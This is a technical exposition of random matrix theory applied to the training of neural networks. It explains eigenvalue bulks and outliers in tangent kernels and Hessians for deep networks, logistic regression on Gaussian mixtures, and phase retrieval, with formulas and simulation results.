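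The variance of the eigenvalues follows a simpler rule, $v_\ell = \zeta^2 v_{\ell-1} + n/N_\ell$. When each layer has twice as many units as there are examples, $n/N_\ell = 0.5$, and the variance of a linear network grows by 0.5 per layer without limit. With the ReLU's value of $\zeta$, the variance settles at about 1.08, and the influence of the input variance shrinks by nearly half at each layer. With $\zeta = 0$, the eigenvalues at every layer follow the Marchenko-Pastur law with variance 0.5, as Pennington and Worah had conjectured. Fan and Wang credit the proof for independent inputs to Benigni and Péché.

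The tangent kernel is a weighted sum of these layer matrices plus a multiple of the identity. For one hidden layer with feature matrix $X_1$ and input matrix $X_0$, its spectrum approaches that of

$$(\eta'-\zeta)\,I + X_1^\top X_1 + \zeta\,X_0^\top X_0.$$

The identity term keeps the bulk away from zero. With the shifted ReLU's constants, the bulk starts at 0.73 or higher, so no large group of training errors decays very slowly.

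Fan and Wang's predictions matched networks with five hidden layers, both for Gaussian inputs and 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. They first removed the ten directions of largest variance from the photographs, because real images are far from perpendicular to one another. Without this step, the prediction for the last layer's features still held, but the one for the tangent kernel did not.

### What changes when the features learn

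If the kernel stays fixed during training, so does the sharpness under squared loss. But Cohen and colleagues found that the sharpness of ordinary networks rises during training. Fan and Wang saw a related change when they trained a network with three hidden layers of width 800 to imitate a single unit. The bulk of the eigenvalues spread out, and large outliers appeared that no fixed-kernel theory can produce. The top two eigenvectors of the last layer's feature matrix accounted for 96% of the variance of the training labels.

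Under the maximal update parameterization, or μP, one divides the output by $N$ instead of $\sqrt N$ and multiplies the learning rate by $N$, which lets the network keep learning features at any width. After adjusting for the new learning rate, Jacot and colleagues found that $G$ is unchanged at initialization while $R$ is larger by a factor of $\sqrt N$, so the usual reason for dropping $R$ in wide networks no longer holds. They could not follow the spectrum through training in this case.

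More recent work focuses on the learning rate, because μP lets practitioners tune it on a small network and reuse it on a large one. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) shows that for deep linear networks the best learning rate tends to a nonzero constant as width grows, whereas in the standard parameterization it tends to zero. *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (2025) finds that in the NTK parameterization the best rate rises with width, because feature learning weakens as $1/\sqrt N$. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) found that under μP and at small learning rates, sharpness was about the same at all widths, which is consistent with these results.

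In *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026) trace the constant learning rate to an outlier. During training, a weight matrix is its random initial value plus a sum of rank-one updates. The standard theory of outliers does not cover this sum, because the updates depend on the initial matrix. Lauditi et al. account for this dependence and again reduce the search for outliers to a small determinant, which gives the time when each outlier leaves the bulk.

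In deep linear networks, they find that the largest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel sets the largest stable learning rate. Once this eigenvalue has separated from the bulk, it grows almost identically at all widths under μP, but not in the NTK parameterization. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, the bulk of a hidden layer's weight spectrum stayed in place while a few outliers moved away from it, with little difference between widths of 256 and 2,048.

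Some of these outliers do not reflect anything the network has learned. *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (2026) describes outliers that mini-batch training creates in directions that carry no information about the target.

The spectrum also stops separating into a fixed bulk and a few outliers when a network has very many outputs. In language models with a vocabulary of about 50,000 and a width of a few hundred to about 1,500, Lauditi and colleagues found that training reshaped the whole bulk of the weight spectra. They could reproduce this only in a linear network after a single gradient step. For nonlinear networks, their theory of outliers still requires the width to go to infinity while the batch size and number of steps stay fixed.

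## Logistic regression on Gaussian mixtures: where outliers come from

The outliers so far came from inputs or features with extra variance in one direction or a nonzero mean. In logistic regression, the model's parameters can also produce them. The model is still linear in its parameters, but its loss is not quadratic, so the Hessian changes with the parameters. Outliers can therefore appear, move and split during training.

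### A covariance matrix in which samples count unequally

Binary logistic regression computes a score $h = w^\top x$ and predicts the label $y = 1$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-h})$ and $y=-1$ otherwise. Its penalty is $\ln(1+e^{-yh})$. Since the score is linear in $w$, the residual part is zero and the Hessian is

$$H = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n D_i\,x_ix_i^\top = \frac1n XDX^\top, \qquad D_i = \frac{\partial^2\ell}{\partial h^2}(y_i, w^\top x_i).$$

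This is the Hessian of linear regression with a weight $D_i$ on each sample. For the logistic loss, $D = 1/(2+e^h+e^{-h})$, where $h$ is the sample's score. This weight is 1/4 at $h = 0$ and close to zero for confident predictions. The same weight appears in the Gauss-Newton matrix of a network classifier.

The classical theory of weighted sample covariance matrices assumes that the weights are independent of the samples, but here each weight $D_i$ is a function of $x_i$. Liao and Mahoney (2021) analyzed this case for any loss and for labels that depend on the input only through $w_*^\top x$, where $w_*$ is an unknown true parameter vector. They assume Gaussian inputs with mean $\mu$ and covariance $C$, and a vector $w$ not fitted to the same data.

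### The bulk equation

Take inputs with mean zero and covariance $I$, and repeat the leave-one-out argument for linear regression. Taking the trace of $HQ = I + zQ$ gives

$$1 + z\,m(z) = \frac1p\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{D_i}{n}\,x_i^\top Q\,x_i = \frac1p\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{D_i a_i}{1+D_i a_i}, \qquad a_i = \frac1n x_i^\top Q_{-i}\,x_i.$$

The matrix $Q_{-i}$ contains the other samples and their weights, but nothing that depends on $x_i$. The trace lemma therefore still gives $a_i \approx c\,m(z)$. It does so whatever the value of $D_i$, because $D_i$ depends on at most two of the $p$ components of $x_i$ (those along $w$ and $w_*$), and two components hardly affect a sum over $p$ of them. Replacing the sum over samples with an expectation gives $1+zm = m\,\mathbb E[D/(1+cDm)]$, or

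$$m = \frac{1}{\mathbb E\Big[\dfrac{D}{1+cDm}\Big] - z}.$$

For $D = 1$ this is the Marchenko-Pastur equation. In general, the bulk is the same as if the sample weights had been drawn independently of the inputs.

Solving for $z$ gives $z = \mathbb E[D/(1+cDm)] - 1/m$, so the expectation is the R-transform of the bulk. Its first two coefficients are the eigenvalues' mean, $\mathbb E[D]$, and variance, $c\,\mathbb E[D^2]$. For the logistic loss and a parameter vector of length 1, $D$ has mean 0.207 and a standard deviation equal to 22% of its mean, so the standard deviation of the eigenvalues is only 2.5% larger than under a Marchenko-Pastur law with the same mean.

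This accounts for Liao and Mahoney's observation that the spectrum of logistic regression looks like a rescaled Marchenko-Pastur law. They use the resemblance to explain why acceleration methods designed for that law had worked reasonably well on logistic regression. They also warn that the resemblance is fragile, because it depends on the combination of the logistic model, the logistic loss and uncorrelated inputs.

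### Bounded, unbounded and split bulks

Under the exponential loss $e^{-yh}$, which uses the same labels, $D = e^{-yh}$ has no upper limit. If the labels are coin flips and the parameter vector has length 1, $D$ is log-normal and the standard deviation of the eigenvalues is 65% larger than under the Marchenko-Pastur law with the same mean. The bulk also has no upper edge. The term for one sample, $D_i x_ix_i^\top/n$, has an eigenvalue of about $cD_i$, and the largest eigenvalue of $H$ is at least as big. Among 6,000 samples, the largest $D_i$ is typically about 40. In 800 dimensions, that sample alone raises the largest eigenvalue of $H$ above 5, whereas under the logistic loss no sample can contribute more than 0.033.

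Liao and Mahoney prove that the bulk is bounded exactly when both the sample weights and the eigenvalues of the input covariance are. They compared the predicted bulks with simulated Hessians at $p = 800$ and $n = 6{,}000$, or 7.5 samples per dimension:

| Model and loss | Input covariance | Range of $D$ | Shape of the bulk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic model, logistic loss | identity | 0 to 1/4 | bounded, one piece |
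| Logistic model, logistic loss | half the variances 1, half 2 | 0 to 1/4 | bounded, one piece |
| Logistic model, logistic loss | half the variances 1, half 4 | 0 to 1/4 | bounded, two pieces |
| Logistic model, exponential loss | identity | 0 to infinity | no upper edge |
| Phase retrieval, squared error | identity | unbounded in both directions | many negative eigenvalues, no edges |

In each case the histogram of eigenvalues followed the predicted density. The proofs require Gaussian inputs, but in further simulations with 800 dimensions and 1,200 samples, the prediction also held for inputs of $\pm1$ and inputs from a Student-t distribution with 7 degrees of freedom.

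Liao and Mahoney point out that the largest eigenvalue in the phase retrieval simulation looked isolated only because the matrix was finite. The bulk is unbounded, so its tail extends past any fixed position as the matrix grows, and the eigenvalue becomes part of the bulk. They therefore restrict their theory of outliers to bounded sample weights.

### One condition for every outlier

The leave-one-out argument gives the whole deterministic equivalent as well as its trace. In the product $HQ$, the Sherman-Morrison formula turns each term $D_ix_ix_i^\top Q$ into $D_ix_ix_i^\top Q_{-i}/(1+cD_im)$. Averaging over the independent $x_i$ and $Q_{-i}$ then yields

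$$\bar Q(z) = \Big(\mathbb E\Big[\frac{D\,xx^\top}{1+cDm(z)}\Big] - zI\Big)^{-1}.$$

(For a general covariance, $s(z)$ replaces $cm(z)$, as in linear regression.) In directions perpendicular to $\mu$, $w$ and $w_*$, the input is independent of $D$ and has variance 1. The expectation is therefore $\mathbb E[D/(1+cDm)]$ times the identity, plus a correction of rank at most three. The multiple of the identity gives the bulk, and the correction can produce outliers, which Liao and Mahoney find from the determinant of a $3\times3$ matrix.

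If a unit vector $e$ is an eigenvector of the correction, the determinant reduces to a single equation for the position $z$ of the outlier:

$$z = \mathbb E\Big[\frac{D\,(e^\top x)^2}{1+cDm(z)}\Big].$$

With unlimited data ($c=0$), the right-hand side is the average curvature along $e$. An outlier therefore requires a direction in which the inputs are unusually large, or in which large inputs get unusually high or low weights. As in the BBP transition, the equation has a solution outside the bulk only if this effect is strong enough given the number of samples.

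### An outlier from the mean of the data

When $w = 0$, every score is zero and every $D_i$ is $1/4$. If the inputs have mean $\mu$, the average of $(e^\top x)^2$ along $\mu$ is $1+\rho$, where $\rho = \|\mu\|^2$, and the equation gives

$$z = \tfrac14\,(1+\rho)\Big(1+\frac c\rho\Big) \quad\text{for } \rho > \sqrt c.$$

Apart from the factor of $1/4$, this is the outlier formula from linear regression with signal strength $\rho$. The overlap between the eigenvector and the mean is also the same. Liao and Mahoney checked both in simulations with 512 dimensions and 2,048 samples. For $\rho = 0.8$, the predicted outlier is at 0.591, just above the edge of the bulk at 0.5625.

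This outlier can disappear for some choices of the parameters $w$. In two of the simulations with 800 dimensions and 6,000 samples, the mean had length 1, well above the threshold of $\rho = 0.37$. With a random $w$, which in high dimensions is nearly perpendicular to $\mu$, the bulk ended at about 0.39 and the outlier lay at about 0.47. With $w = \mu$, no outlier appeared, because inputs far out along $\mu$ have high scores and so low sample weights, which cancels most of the extra curvature. With unlimited data, the curvature along $\mu$ would be only 21% higher than in other directions, compared with 100% for the random $w$. At 7.5 samples per dimension, a 21% excess is too small to produce an eigenvalue outside the bulk.

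### An outlier from the parameters alone

An outlier can appear even when the inputs have mean zero and so contain no signal. Inputs with the largest components along $w$ still have the most extreme scores and therefore the lowest sample weights, so the curvature is lower in that direction. For $\|w\| = 2$ and unlimited data, it is 0.061 along $w$ and 0.151 in every direction orthogonal to $w$. With ten samples per dimension, the equations give a bulk between 0.064 and 0.28 and an outlier below it at 0.052. The outlier raises the condition number from 4.4 to 5.4, and gradient descent is slowest along the direction that changes the length of $w$.

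For the logistic loss, $D$ does not depend on the label, so the true parameter vector $w_*$ does not affect this outlier. Liao and Mahoney set $w_* = 0$ in their simulation, which makes the labels coin flips, and the outlier still appeared. An isolated eigenvalue therefore does not prove that the data contain anything to learn. In phase retrieval, $D$ depends on the label, so an outlier's eigenvector can point toward the true parameters.

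This outlier also behaves differently as its cause, the length of $w$, grows. At ten samples per dimension, there is no outlier for $\|w\| = 1$. One separates from the bulk at larger lengths, but the gap eventually narrows again because nearly all predictions become confident and both the outlier and the bulk's lower edge approach zero. Meanwhile, its eigenvector aligns ever more closely with $w$, with a squared overlap of already 0.85 at $\|w\|=2$. Statisticians often take a small gap as a sign that an eigenvector is unreliable, but that rule fails here.

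### Several classes and a small matrix of inner products

Deep image classifiers have outliers related to their classes, and a Gaussian mixture is the simplest kind of data that has classes. Ben Arous, Gheissari and colleagues (2025), in *Local geometry of high-dimensional mixture models*, let each input be the mean $\mu_a$ of its class plus Gaussian noise of variance $1/\lambda$ in every direction. The number $\lambda$ (here not an eigenvalue) is the signal-to-noise ratio. The model has one parameter vector $w_b$ for each of $k$ classes and predicts class $b$ with probability

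$$\pi_b(x) = \frac{e^{w_b^\top x}}{\sum_{a} e^{w_a^\top x}}.$$

The Hessian of the cross-entropy loss is a $k\times k$ grid of $p\times p$ blocks, where $p$ is the input dimension. The diagonal block for class $b$ is again a weighted sample covariance matrix, with $D = \pi_b(1-\pi_b)$. The theorems describe each block separately rather than the full Hessian. Here $c$ is $p$ divided by the number of samples.

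The sample weight $D$ depends on an input only through its $k$ scores. For an input of class $a$, the scores are jointly Gaussian with means $w_b^\top\mu_a$ and covariances $w_b^\top w_{b'}/\lambda$. The inner products of the parameter vectors with one another and with the class means therefore determine the distribution of $D$, and with it the bulk:

$$m = \frac{1}{\mathbb E\Big[\dfrac{D}{\lambda+cDm}\Big]-z}.$$

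These inner products also determine the outliers. In every direction perpendicular to all the $w_b$ and $\mu_a$, the input is pure noise and independent of $D$, so the deterministic equivalent is a multiple of the identity there. The remaining part is a matrix of size at most $2k\times2k$ whose entries depend on the same inner products. For three classes in 20,000 dimensions, the model has 60,000 parameters, but they affect the block's limiting spectrum only through a symmetric $6\times6$ matrix of inner products, which has 21 distinct entries. Two models with the same inner products have the same limiting spectrum even if their parameters point in different directions. Ben Arous and colleagues simulated this case with four samples per dimension, and the predicted bulk matched the measured one at zero parameters, near the class means and at the optimal classifier.

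### When outliers appear at zero parameters

At $w_b = 0$ all the predicted probabilities are $1/k$, and every sample weight is

$$D = \frac1k\Big(1-\frac1k\Big) = \frac{k-1}{k^2}.$$

The block is then a constant times an ordinary sample covariance matrix. If the classes are equally common and their means are perpendicular and of length 1, the average of $xx^\top$ is

$$\frac1\lambda I + \frac1k\sum_{a=1}^k\mu_a\mu_a^\top = \frac1\lambda\Big(I + \frac\lambda k\sum_{a=1}^k\mu_a\mu_a^\top\Big).$$

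This has the form of the signal model from linear regression, with $k$ signal directions of strength $\lambda/k$ each. The BBP threshold requires a strength above $\sqrt c$, so outliers appear when

$$\lambda > k\sqrt c.$$

For four classes and four samples per dimension, the threshold is $4\times\tfrac12 = 2$. Ben Arous and colleagues derive the same expression, $k$ divided by the square root of the number of samples per dimension, in a different way, as a corollary of their general theory. The edges of the bulk also agree.

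At $\lambda = 4$ the bulk of each block ends at 0.105, and there is one outlier of multiplicity four at 0.117. If the classes are not equally common, a class with a share $p_a$ of the data produces its outlier only when the signal-to-noise ratio $\lambda$ exceeds $\sqrt c/p_a$. With four samples per dimension, this threshold is 1 for a class with half of the data and 10 for a class with 5%.

At this one point, the full Hessian is just as easy to analyze. All its blocks are multiples of the same sample covariance matrix, and its eigenvalues are those of the covariance matrix divided by $k$, each repeated $k-1$ times, plus $p$ zeros. The zeros arise because adding the same vector to every $w_b$ changes no prediction. At $\lambda=4$ the sharpness is 0.156, which allows a learning rate of up to 12.8.

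If the $w_b$ are initialized as random vectors of length about 1, the sample weights vary, and Ben Arous and colleagues find that up to $k$ further outliers can appear. The eigenvectors of these outliers lie along the initial parameters and are perpendicular to all the class means, so they carry no information about the classes. The same was true of the outlier that $w$ alone produced in the binary model.

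### How the inner products move during training

In online stochastic gradient descent, each step uses one new example. A step with learning rate $\eta$ on an example $(x,y)$ changes the inner product of $w_b$ with a class mean by

$$\eta\,\big(\mathbf 1[y=b] - \pi_b(x)\big)\,x^\top\mu_a,$$

where $\mathbf 1[y=b]$ is 1 if the example belongs to class $b$ and 0 otherwise. The average of this change over all possible examples again depends only on the inner products. If $\eta$ is of order $1/n$, the random parts of the steps largely cancel over a number of steps proportional to $n$. In the limit, the matrix $\mathcal G$ of inner products follows an ordinary differential equation,

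$$\frac{d\mathcal G}{dt} = F(\mathcal G),$$

where $t$ is the number of steps times the learning rate. (The parameter vectors also grow slightly longer from the noise in each step, an effect that disappears when the learning rate is small.) Ben Arous, Gheissari and colleagues (2023) had derived this equation for mixtures in *Spectral alignment of stochastic gradient descent for high-dimensional classification tasks*. Inserting its solution into the equations for bulk and outliers gives the spectrum at every moment of training.

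### The first split

Start at zero parameters and watch the block for class 1. The learning rule gives, at the start,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,w_b^\top\mu_a = \frac1k\Big(1-\frac1k\Big) \ \text{ for } a=b, \qquad -\frac1{k^2} \ \text{ for } a\ne b.$$

The model therefore raises its probability of class 1 on inputs from that class and lowers it on all others. The slope of $\pi(1-\pi)$ at $\pi = 1/k$ is $1-2/k$, which is positive for three or more classes, so the sample weights rise for inputs from class 1 and fall for the rest. With four classes, to first order in $t$, the average weight rises by $12.5\%$ times $t$ in class 1 and falls by $4.2\%$ times $t$ in each of the others. These changes cancel over the whole data set, so the bulk stays where it is.

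The change does affect the outliers, because the curvature along a class mean depends mainly on the inputs from that class. Ben Arous and colleagues prove that the $k$-fold outlier splits immediately. One eigenvalue rises, and its eigenvector turns toward the mean of class 1, while the other $k-1$ eigenvalues fall. In simulations with three classes and 20,000 dimensions, the split was visible after $n/5$ steps and clear after $3n/5$.

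The rates contain the factor $k-2$, so with two classes there is no split to first order. The sample weight is then at its maximum of $1/4$, where small changes in the probabilities hardly affect it.

Training can also create an outlier. If $\lambda$ is slightly below $k\sqrt c$, the spectrum has no outliers at the start of training. As the sample weights change, the equation for the direction of class 1 gains a solution. A single eigenvalue then leaves the bulk, in a BBP transition controlled by training time instead of signal strength.

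For any fixed set of inner products, outliers exist once $\lambda$ is large enough, because the bulk shrinks in proportion to $1/\lambda$ while the curvature along the class means approaches a positive limit. The proof does not show that there is a single threshold. The sample weights also change with $\lambda$, so an outlier might appear, vanish and reappear as $\lambda$ increases.

### The gradient matrix has different outliers

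Researchers often replace the Hessian with the average of $\nabla\ell\,\nabla\ell^\top$ over the examples, which needs only first derivatives. Ben Arous and colleagues call this the gradient matrix. Its blocks are also weighted sample covariance matrices, but the sample weight for class $b$ is $(\mathbf 1[y=b]-\pi_b)^2$. At zero parameters, this weight is $(k-1)^2/k^2$ for inputs from class $b$ and $1/k^2$ for all others, so the gradient matrix depends on the labels even though the Hessian at this point does not.

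For four equally common classes and four samples per dimension, the equations give these thresholds:

| Block for class 1 | $D$, inputs from class 1 | $D$, other inputs | $\lambda$ needed for the outlier along $\mu_1$ | $\lambda$ needed for the other three outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian | 3/16 | 3/16 | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient matrix | 9/16 | 1/16 | 1.0 | 17 |

The Hessian and the gradient matrix have the same average sample weight, but their outliers agree only when the signal is very weak or very strong. At signal strengths between 1 and 2, the gradient matrix has one outlier and the Hessian has none. Between 2 and 17, the Hessian has four outliers and the gradient matrix has one. In both ranges, counting outliers to find the number of classes would give different answers for the two matrices. Simulations with three classes confirmed that the gradient matrix's outliers emerge in two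 stages. With two classes, the blocks of the two matrices are identical when all parameters are zero.

### From small noise to exact thresholds

The theorems in the 2023 paper by Ben Arous and colleagues assume a large signal-to-noise ratio $\lambda$ and many samples per dimension, and they are accurate up to errors of order $1/\lambda$. The bulk eigenvalues are themselves of order $1/\lambda$, so the theorems could not describe the bulk's shape or the signal strength at which an outlier leaves it. The 2025 theory gives both for any fixed $\lambda$ and any fixed number of samples per dimension.

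The rougher method did establish that, after a number of steps proportional to the dimension, each parameter vector lies almost entirely in the span of the top $k$ eigenvectors of its own block and stays there. At a random start, it has almost no component in that span.

The 2023 paper also covers a two-layer ReLU network on a problem that no linear classifier can solve. The data form four clusters, with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ in one class and $\nu$ and $-\nu$ in the other. In simulations with 20 hidden units, the Hessian block for the output weights began with a single outlier, caused by the positive mean of ReLU outputs. Four outliers then separated from the rest during training, one for each cluster, although there are only two classes.

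With positive probability, training on this problem ends at a poor classifier that has missed some clusters. In those runs, fewer outliers emerged in the gradient matrix, and their number matched the number of clusters the network had learned to recognize. Ben Arous and colleagues suggest that one could use this count to decide when to stop training. The exact theory of 2025 extends to the first layer of such networks if the activation is smooth, but nobody has yet derived the signal strengths at which the outliers emerge.

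### Fresh data and training data

All these Hessians are computed on data that were not used to choose the parameters. The leave-one-out argument requires this because, if $w$ was fitted to the samples, removing $x_i$ also changes $w$, and with it the weight of every other sample. The theorems about training therefore describe the Hessian on a separate test set. In simulations, Ben Arous and colleagues found nearly the same spectra when they instead used the training data from a single pass. For their 2023 results, they could prove that using the training data makes no difference only if the number of samples grows slightly faster than the dimension, like $p\log p$.

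Fitting a model to convergence on a fixed data set creates a stronger dependence. Asgari, Montanari and Saeed (2025), in *Local minima of the empirical risk in high dimension*, treat this case for convex losses, including logistic regression with any number of classes. They count critical points with the Kac-Rice formula, as in the spin glass, and find the Hessian's bulk at the minimizer. For a binary model, the bulk satisfies the same equation as before with a different distribution of $D$, because the rest of each input is still independent of its weight given the scores.

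The new distribution comes from a simple shift of the scores. Let $g$ be a score with the distribution that the fitted model produces on fresh inputs. Without regularization, the corresponding score $v$ on a training example solves

$$v = g - s\,\ell'(v), \qquad s = c\,m(0),$$

where $\ell'$ is the derivative of the penalty for that example's label. Fitting pulls each training score toward its own label, and the pull is stronger with fewer samples per dimension. With $s = 4/3$, for example, a fresh score of 0 becomes a training score of 0.5 if the label is 1, which lowers the sample weight from 0.25 to 0.235. The result requires Gaussian inputs and, without a regularizer, more samples than dimensions.

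## Phase retrieval: outliers that let gradient descent find the signal

Phase retrieval means recovering an unknown vector $w_*$ from the squares of its inner products with random vectors, $y_i = (w_*^\top x_i)^2$. The problem comes from imaging, where detectors measure the intensity of light but not its phase. With real numbers, the missing information is only the sign of each inner product.

In logistic regression, an outlier could come from the model's own parameters and carry no information about the data. In phase retrieval, the important outlier is a negative eigenvalue at the lower end of the spectrum, and its eigenvector points partly toward $w_*$. Gradient descent depends on this outlier because the slope of the loss at a random start contains no information about where $w_*$ is.

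### Why the slope does not help

Let the inputs be standard Gaussian and let $w$ and $w_*$ have length 1. Write $h = w^\top x$ and $h_* = w_*^\top x$ for the two scores of an input, and $q = w^\top w_*$ for the overlap. With the penalty $\ell = \frac14(h^2-h_*^2)^2$ and unlimited data, the loss is

$$L = \tfrac14\big(3 + 3 - 2(1+2q^2)\big) = 1 - q^2.$$

The loss is lowest at $q = 1$ and $q = -1$, since $w_*$ and $-w_*$ produce the same labels. This symmetry also makes the slope zero at $q = 0$. A random starting vector has an overlap of about $1/\sqrt p$, or 0.03 in 1,000 dimensions, and the loss is almost flat at such a small overlap. A finite sample adds noise to the gradient, but the noise is of the same order along $w_*$ as along any other direction.

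The second derivative does contain information about $w_*$. At $q=0$ the Hessian on the sphere has the eigenvalue $-2$ along $w_*$ and 0 in every other direction. Gradient descent with very small steps then obeys $\dot q = 2q(1-q^2)$, so a small overlap grows exponentially. The time needed to go from $q = 1/\sqrt p$ to $q = \frac12$, measured as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, grows like $\log p$. It is 1.45 in 1,000 dimensions and 3.18 in a million.

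With limited data, sampling spreads the zero eigenvalues into a bulk. Whether gradient descent can still find $w_*$ depends on whether the negative eigenvalue stays outside that bulk.

### The equations for the transition

For a finite sample, the Hessian on the sphere is

$$H = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n D_i\,x_ix_i^\top - \mu I, \qquad D = \frac{\partial^2\ell}{\partial h^2}, \qquad \mu = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n h_i\,\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial h}(h_i,h_{*i}),$$

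restricted to directions perpendicular to $w$. The term $\mu I$ comes from the curvature of the sphere, as in the spin glass. For the penalty above, $D = 2h^2 + (h^2-h_*^2)$. The first term belongs to the Gauss-Newton matrix and the second to the residual part. The sample weight $D$ is negative when $h_*^2 > 3h^2$. Inputs with a large component along $w_*$ have a large $h_*^2$ and therefore tend to get negative weights, which lowers the curvature along $w_*$.

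With this penalty $D$ has no lower limit, and at a random start neither does the bulk, so no eigenvalue can lie below it. Much of the later work therefore uses a relative error,

$$\ell_a = \frac{(h^2-h_*^2)^2}{a+h_*^2}, \qquad D = \frac{4\,(3h^2-h_*^2)}{a+h_*^2} > -4,$$

where $a$ is a positive constant.

At zero overlap, the leave-one-out argument gives the same two equations as in logistic regression. Leaving out the shift by $\mu$, the bulk and the outlier satisfy

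$$z = \mathbb E\Big[\frac{D}{1+cDm}\Big] - \frac1m, \qquad z = \mathbb E\Big[\frac{D\,h_*^2}{1+cDm}\Big].$$

At an ordinary lower edge of the bulk, the derivative of the first expression with respect to $m$ is zero. The outlier reaches the edge when both expressions give the same $z$ there. The transition is therefore determined by

$$c\,\mathbb E\Big[\Big(\frac{mD}{1+cmD}\Big)^2\Big] = 1, \qquad \mathbb E\Big[\frac{mD\,(1-h_*^2)}{1+cmD}\Big] = 1.$$

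The unknowns are the dimension ratio $c$ and the value of $m$ at the edge. The factor $1 - h_*^2$ compares an ordinary direction, in which the inputs have mean square 1, with the direction of $w_*$. The shift $\mu$ drops out, but it still affects whether the outlier is negative.

Training affects the transition only through the joint distribution of $h$ and $h_*$ over the samples. At a random initialization, $h$ and $h_*$ are independent Gaussians. Each training step then changes their joint distribution, which shifts the transition.

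### The plateau where training stalls

Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues (2020), in *Complex Dynamics in Simple Neural Networks*, applied this idea to the points where gradient descent gets stuck. They used the plain squared penalty in up to 16,384 dimensions. When they shuffled the labels as a control, leaving no signal to find, the loss settled on a plateau. With the true labels, the loss first approached the same plateau. It stayed there with 6 samples per dimension and soon fell to zero with 18 or 24. With 12, only some runs escaped.

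They tracked the Hessian during a run with 2,048 dimensions and 10 samples per dimension. At about step 1,210, as the loss crossed the plateau level, a single eigenvalue separated from the lower end of the bulk. The run then converged to $w_*$. In further runs at this loss level, the eigenvector's overlap with $w_*$ rose from near zero once there were enough samples per dimension. The overlap fluctuated most around this transition.

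Physicists call the points on the plateau threshold states. In spin glasses, gradient descent stalls where the lower edge of the bulk touches zero, and Sarao Mannelli and his co-authors assumed the same for phase retrieval. Any eigenvalue that drops below such a bulk is negative, so the apparent minimum becomes a saddle with a way down toward the signal.

To calculate where this happens, they needed the joint distribution of $h$ and $h_*$ on the plateau. They estimated it with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, and obtained a threshold of 13.8 samples per dimension. Earlier proofs required the number of samples to grow faster than the dimension, by powers of $\log p$. A finite threshold suggests that a fixed number of samples per dimension is enough.

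The number itself did not match the simulations, in which gradient descent generally succeeded with fewer than about 7 samples per dimension. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues could not explain the difference.

### Early curvature that training destroys

In *From Zero to Hero*, Bonnaire, Biroli and Cammarota (2024) found a likely explanation by looking at the Hessian before the plateau. They used the relative error with $a = 1$ and solved the transition equations at different times during training. The threshold is only 1.13 samples per dimension at a random start, but on the plateau it is 6.55 with the joint distribution taken from simulations, or 6.9 with the replica method.

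Between 1.13 and 6.55 samples per dimension, gradient descent starts at a point with a descent direction toward $w_*$ and then moves to a region without one. At 5.05 samples per dimension, for example, the informative eigenvalue joins the bulk at time 3. The overlap with $w_*$ starts at $1/\sqrt p$ and needs a time of order $\log p$ to become sizable. This time is infinite in infinite dimensions, so the descent direction disappears before it can have any effect, but in a few thousand dimensions the overlap can become large enough before the direction disappears.

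In one run with 2,048 dimensions and 3.1 samples per dimension, the loss fell quickly to a plateau and stayed there for most of the run. Meanwhile, the magnitude of the overlap kept growing and reached about 0.4. The Hessian still had a negative eigenvalue at that overlap, and gradient descent went on to reach $-w_*$, which is an equally good solution. At this ratio, the plateau states where gradient descent gets trapped all have zero overlap, and the run had already moved away from them.

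Because the escape time grows only logarithmically, simulating larger systems hardly helps to test the infinite-dimensional prediction. Bonnaire and colleagues instead removed the head start by holding the overlap at zero for the first 60,000 steps and then releasing it. The success rates for 512, 1,024 and 2,048 dimensions then rose at about the same place, near 5.5 samples per dimension. This is closer to 6.55 than before, but they did not resolve the remaining gap.

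They also tried the opposite, starting gradient descent at the eigenvector for the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian at a random point. Full recovery then began at about 2.14 samples per dimension. Between 1.13 and 2.14, the runs ended at minima that overlap only partly with $w_*$.

### Counting the minima

*Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes* (Maillard, Bonnaire and Biroli, 2026) uses the Kac-Rice formula to calculate when the bad minima that could trap gradient descent disappear. The formula was manageable for the spin glass because the Hessian at a critical point is a shifted Gaussian matrix. But in phase retrieval, the Hessian's spectrum depends on how the pairs $(h_i, h_{*i})$ are distributed over the samples.

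The calculation therefore fixes this distribution first. The bulk equation then gives the determinant in the Kac-Rice formula. Distributions that differ from the Gaussian one are exponentially unlikely, so the calculation must weigh their probability against the number of critical points they allow. Maillard and his co-authors reduced the search for the dominant distribution to finding a few numbers, which takes about a minute on a laptop.

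The bulk alone cannot identify a minimum, because a saddle with a few negative eigenvalues has the same bulk. If only the bulk must be non-negative, the predicted number of critical points at zero overlap stays exponentially large at every finite number of samples per dimension. With the added requirement that the curvature along $w_*$ be non-negative, this number reaches zero at 7.49 samples per dimension for the relative error with $a = 0.01$.

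Many of the points counted below this value are still not minima. The outlier equation extends to points with nonzero overlap if one replaces $h_*^2$ with $(h_*-qh)^2/(1-q^2)$, and it can be applied to the distribution that the count supplies. At zero overlap and $a=0.01$ it gives the following picture:

| Samples per dimension | Points counted as minima at zero overlap |
|---|---|
| below 2.76 | stable at every loss |
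| 2.76 to 4.39 | those with the highest loss have a negative outlier, and the instability spreads downward |
| 4.39 to 7.49 | all have a negative outlier |
| above 7.49 | none |

At 6.5 samples per dimension, the average count is still about $e^{0.007p}$, or $10^{30}$ in 10,000 dimensions, but all these points are saddles. The curvature along $w_*$ can be non-negative at such a point because the eigenvector of the negative outlier only partly overlaps with $w_*$.

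Maillard and colleagues compared the predictions with at least 1,000 runs of gradient descent per setting in 512 dimensions, again holding the overlap fixed at first. Gradient descent from random starts began to succeed at about the ratio where the most numerous minima become unstable. An earlier finite-size analysis of the same loss had put the transition at about 4.0. Gradient descent thus succeeds well before the count of minima reaches zero.

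Failed runs ended at losses close to those of the most numerous minima. At 3.5 and 4.5 samples per dimension, their Hessian spectra also matched the predictions, including the tails. At these points $h^2$ is close to $h_*^2$ for most samples although $w$ is perpendicular to $w_*$, so the model has fitted most of the labels without learning anything about the signal that generated them.

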